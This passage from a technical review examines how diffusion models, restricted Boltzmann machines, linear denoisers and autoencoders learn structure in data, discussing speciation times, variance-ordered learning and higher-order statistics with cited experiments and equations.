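Biroli and colleagues varied the system size for data made of two Gaussian clusters. They ran the generation back to time t, made two copies of the partly generated sample, and let the copies continue with independent noise. The probability that both copies end in the same cluster rises from one half to 1 as t decreases. This rise becomes steeper in higher dimensions when plotted against t/t_S, and it agrees with their formula. In unscaled time, however, its width stays about the same while t_S grows as half the logarithm of the dimension. The single-pattern RBM behaves similarly: its waiting time grows as log N, but the length of its final stage does not.

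They repeated the copying experiment with networks trained on five sets of images, each with two classes, and used a separate classifier to decide which class each copy ended in.

| Images | Numbers per image | Largest eigenvalue Λ | Predicted t_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
| ImageNet, 16×16 pixels | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 |
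| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 |

The experiment supports the predicted time better than it supports a sharp transition. Dividing time by the predicted t_S made the five curves look alike. The two ImageNet sets are the closest thing to a comparison across sizes. The set with four times as many pixels has an eigenvalue about four times as large, as expected if the classes differ in large-scale features. But two sizes are too few to establish a transition, and an eigenvalue of 3.05 is not very large, since setting the two variances exactly equal would give a time of 0.70 instead of 0.56.

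In other trained networks, the evidence is a sudden change at one size. Raya and Ambrogioni started generation late, giving the network pure noise in place of the partly cleaned image it would normally have by then. On all the image sets they tried, quality stayed roughly constant as the start was delayed, up to some point, and then deteriorated sharply. The early steps can therefore be skipped. With ten generation steps on 32×32 face images, a late start improved a standard quality score from 26.79 to 11.05 (lower is better).

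*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) considers data built in levels, where a class determines large features, which determine smaller ones. If we add noise to an image up to some time and then remove it, the probability of recovering the same class drops suddenly once that time passes a threshold, while smaller features change in a different way. Experiments with networks trained on ImageNet were consistent with this. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds a susceptibility measurement, using 344 images with 128 noising and denoising runs each. The susceptibility peaked at the class transition, where changes were also correlated across the whole image. Without a comparison across sizes, the peak does not confirm a phase transition. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (March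 2026) described a precise connection to the theory of critical phenomena as still lacking.

The eigenvalue rule also extends to discrete data, for which *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a speciation time proportional to ln Λ. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that coupling two types of data gives their common part and their difference separate speciation times. The two correlated patterns in the RBM split in the same way, but during training.

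### Does diffusion training follow the variance?

Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, use the training clock. They study a linear denoiser, a network that multiplies the noisy input by a matrix W to estimate the clean data. At each noise level it has a separate matrix, and training minimizes the average squared error. For noise of variance σ² and a principal direction of variance λ, the corresponding entry w of W follows

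dw/dt = 2η ( λ − (λ + σ²)w )

where η is the learning rate. The entry approaches λ/(λ + σ²) at a rate of 2η(λ + σ²).

When σ² is much larger than λ, it dominates the rate, so the rate differs little between directions. But the correct entry is then close to zero, and a network that starts near zero has almost nothing to learn. The noise levels that matter for the generated samples are those where σ² is at or below λ. There the rate is between 2ηλ and 4ηλ, so the time needed to learn a direction is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

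In a two-layer version, W = PPᵀ, w grows exponentially while it is small, as in the RBM. The growth follows exp(8ηλt), so the time scale is again proportional to 1/λ. Unlike the RBM, the denoiser has no threshold, so it eventually learns even the directions that decay in the RBM. For variances of 5 and 2, its rates differ by a factor of 2.5, compared with 4 for the linear RBM.

Wang and Pehlevan tested the law by generating samples at intervals during training and measuring their variance along the principal directions of the data. They defined a direction's learning time as the time at which the samples' variance along it reaches the geometric mean of its initial and final values, and fitted the learning times to λ^(−α). The last column uses each exponent to calculate how much longer a direction with a tenth of the variance takes to learn.

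| Network and data | Exponent α | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | about 1 | 10 times |
| Fully connected, Gaussian data in 256 dimensions | 1.08 | 12 times |
| Fully connected, faces, variance rising | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Fully connected, faces, variance falling | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| Convolutional U-Net, faces | about 0 | none |

The law still holds with nonlinear units and with weights shared between noise levels, but it holds less well for real images. The face result also depends mostly on directions losing variance, which does not happen in the cascade. Only 57 directions had to gain variance during training, while 2,914 started with too much.

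The last row matters most in practice, because the convolutional U-Net is a standard architecture for image diffusion. It applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. Early in training it generated locally consistent patches instead of blurred faces, and all the directions that needed more variance gained it together. Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this happens because learning a local filter changes many directions at once. Narrow convolutional networks, with 4 channels, still learned strong directions first, whereas wide ones, with 128 channels, learned nearly all directions at the same time.

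None of these experiments tests for a phase transition. Like the linear RBM, the linear denoiser always generates a single Gaussian cloud.

### Autoencoders trained on a magnet

In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) trained nonlinear autoencoders on 300,000 configurations of the two-dimensional Ising magnet, on a 16×16 grid at five temperatures near its phase transition. They varied depth, width, the size of the narrow middle layer (the bottleneck), learning rate, batch size and random seed across 972 runs.

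The shallower networks learned in stages. An output that ignores the input gives an error of about 0.25 per pixel, and an output that fills the grid with each configuration's average gives about 0.1. Networks with a single bottleneck unit mostly stopped at about 0.1, having learned the magnetization. With 8 or 64 bottleneck units, the error fell further as the outputs began to show boundaries between regions of opposite sign. These boundaries determine the energy, which depends on how often neighbouring units agree. In one run, they appeared at around step 1,000. Many of the networks with 16 layers on each side of the bottleneck never reached these stages, and at high learning rates they produced the same output for every input.

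Variance can explain much of why a network learns magnetization before energy, without assuming that it learns simple concepts before abstract ones. The principal directions are waves, as on the ring in the place-cell experiments, and the uniform direction, which here is the magnetization, has the most variance. Shorter waves have less variance, and a network needs them to draw the boundaries. The sequence is therefore consistent with a strongest-first rule and does not require the network to learn anything beyond pairwise correlations.

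Weinmann and Klopotek describe the stages as dynamical regimes and observe that runs differ most during the rapid drops in error between them. They used only one grid size, so whether these drops sharpen in larger systems is unknown.

### Statistics beyond the covariance

Covariance does not capture all structure in data. Suppose four ±1 units are random except that their product is always +1. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the correlation matrix is the identity and the RBM's growth rate is zero in every direction. Binary hidden units can still learn the rule, because they also couple four visible units at a time.

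Even a favourable start makes this slow. Take four ±1 hidden units whose weights all have size w, and let each hidden unit have one negative weight, on a different visible unit each time. The pairwise couplings then cancel, and the leading term of the gradient gives

dw/dt = 2w³

From w = 0.01, the weights take about 2,500 time units to become large if they grow from four-unit structure, and about 4.6 if they grow from pairwise structure, along a direction with a variance of 2. Starting ten times smaller multiplies the four-unit time by 100 but adds only 2.3 to the pairwise time. So when weights start small, pairwise structure is learned first, because its gradient is proportional to w and the gradient from four-unit structure is proportional to w³.

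di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, ask a related question: which interactions is an RBM likely to contain at all? They rewrite the distribution of the visible units as a sum of interactions among one, two, three or more units, and compare four types of hidden unit. An "exponential" unit, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, contributes

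exp(−c) (exp(w₁) − 1)(exp(w₂) − 1) … (exp(wₛ) − 1)

to the interaction among s visible units with values 0 and 1, where c is a constant for that hidden unit. Each additional visible unit brings another factor. If the average of exp(w) − 1 exceeds 1, higher-order interactions are on average stronger than lower-order ones. For Gaussian weights, this happens when the mean plus half the variance exceeds ln 2.

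Binary and rectified hidden units have no such regime in the calculations. In samples of 500 random networks with 5 visible and 500 hidden units, nearly all had weaker interactions at higher orders when the weights were small. With larger weights, this pattern changed only for exponential units, once the weights' standard deviation reached about 0.45.

They then trained small RBMs, mostly with three visible and four hidden units, using exact gradients. When the target had strong single-unit terms, weaker pairs and a still weaker triple, the networks matched its distribution well. When the target had only a triple interaction of strength 1, they learned three nearly independent units and finished within about 2% of the best possible score. This result is not very striking, because three independent units with the correct averages already come within 1.9% of the best possible score, so learning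 the interaction would barely improve it.

The training may also have been too short. The triple interaction makes the units slightly correlated in pairs, and under the growth law for binary hidden units, the strongest direction grows at a rate of about 0.018. A small mode would need about 55 time units to grow by a factor of e. If each of the 2,500 epochs was one update, the run lasted only 2.5 time units at a learning rate of 0.001. An RBM with eight exponential units and large initial weights recovered the triple interaction better than the other types. This confirms that the hidden units and the starting point matter, but it does not establish an order of learning. Di Sarra and Roudi present their result as a bias in what random networks represent, and they do not use system size to test for a phase transition.

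*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) gives direct evidence about the order of learning in feed-forward networks. It found that image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, first rely on the means and covariances of the classes and use higher-order statistics only later. This order resembles the one in the four-unit example, although a classifier learns what distinguishes the classes and need not reproduce the images.

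*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to text. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and builds copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions among words only up to a chosen order. During training, the part of the prediction error that depends on low-order interactions levelled off while the network was still learning higher-order ones.

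Here the transformer learns interactions between words in order of how many words they involve. In the cascade, a model learns directions within the pairwise correlations in order of decreasing variance. A transformer could follow the first order without following the second. Also, the experiment measures prediction error, which can level off gradually. It does not show that the model's samples split into clusters or that any change becomes sharper in a larger network.
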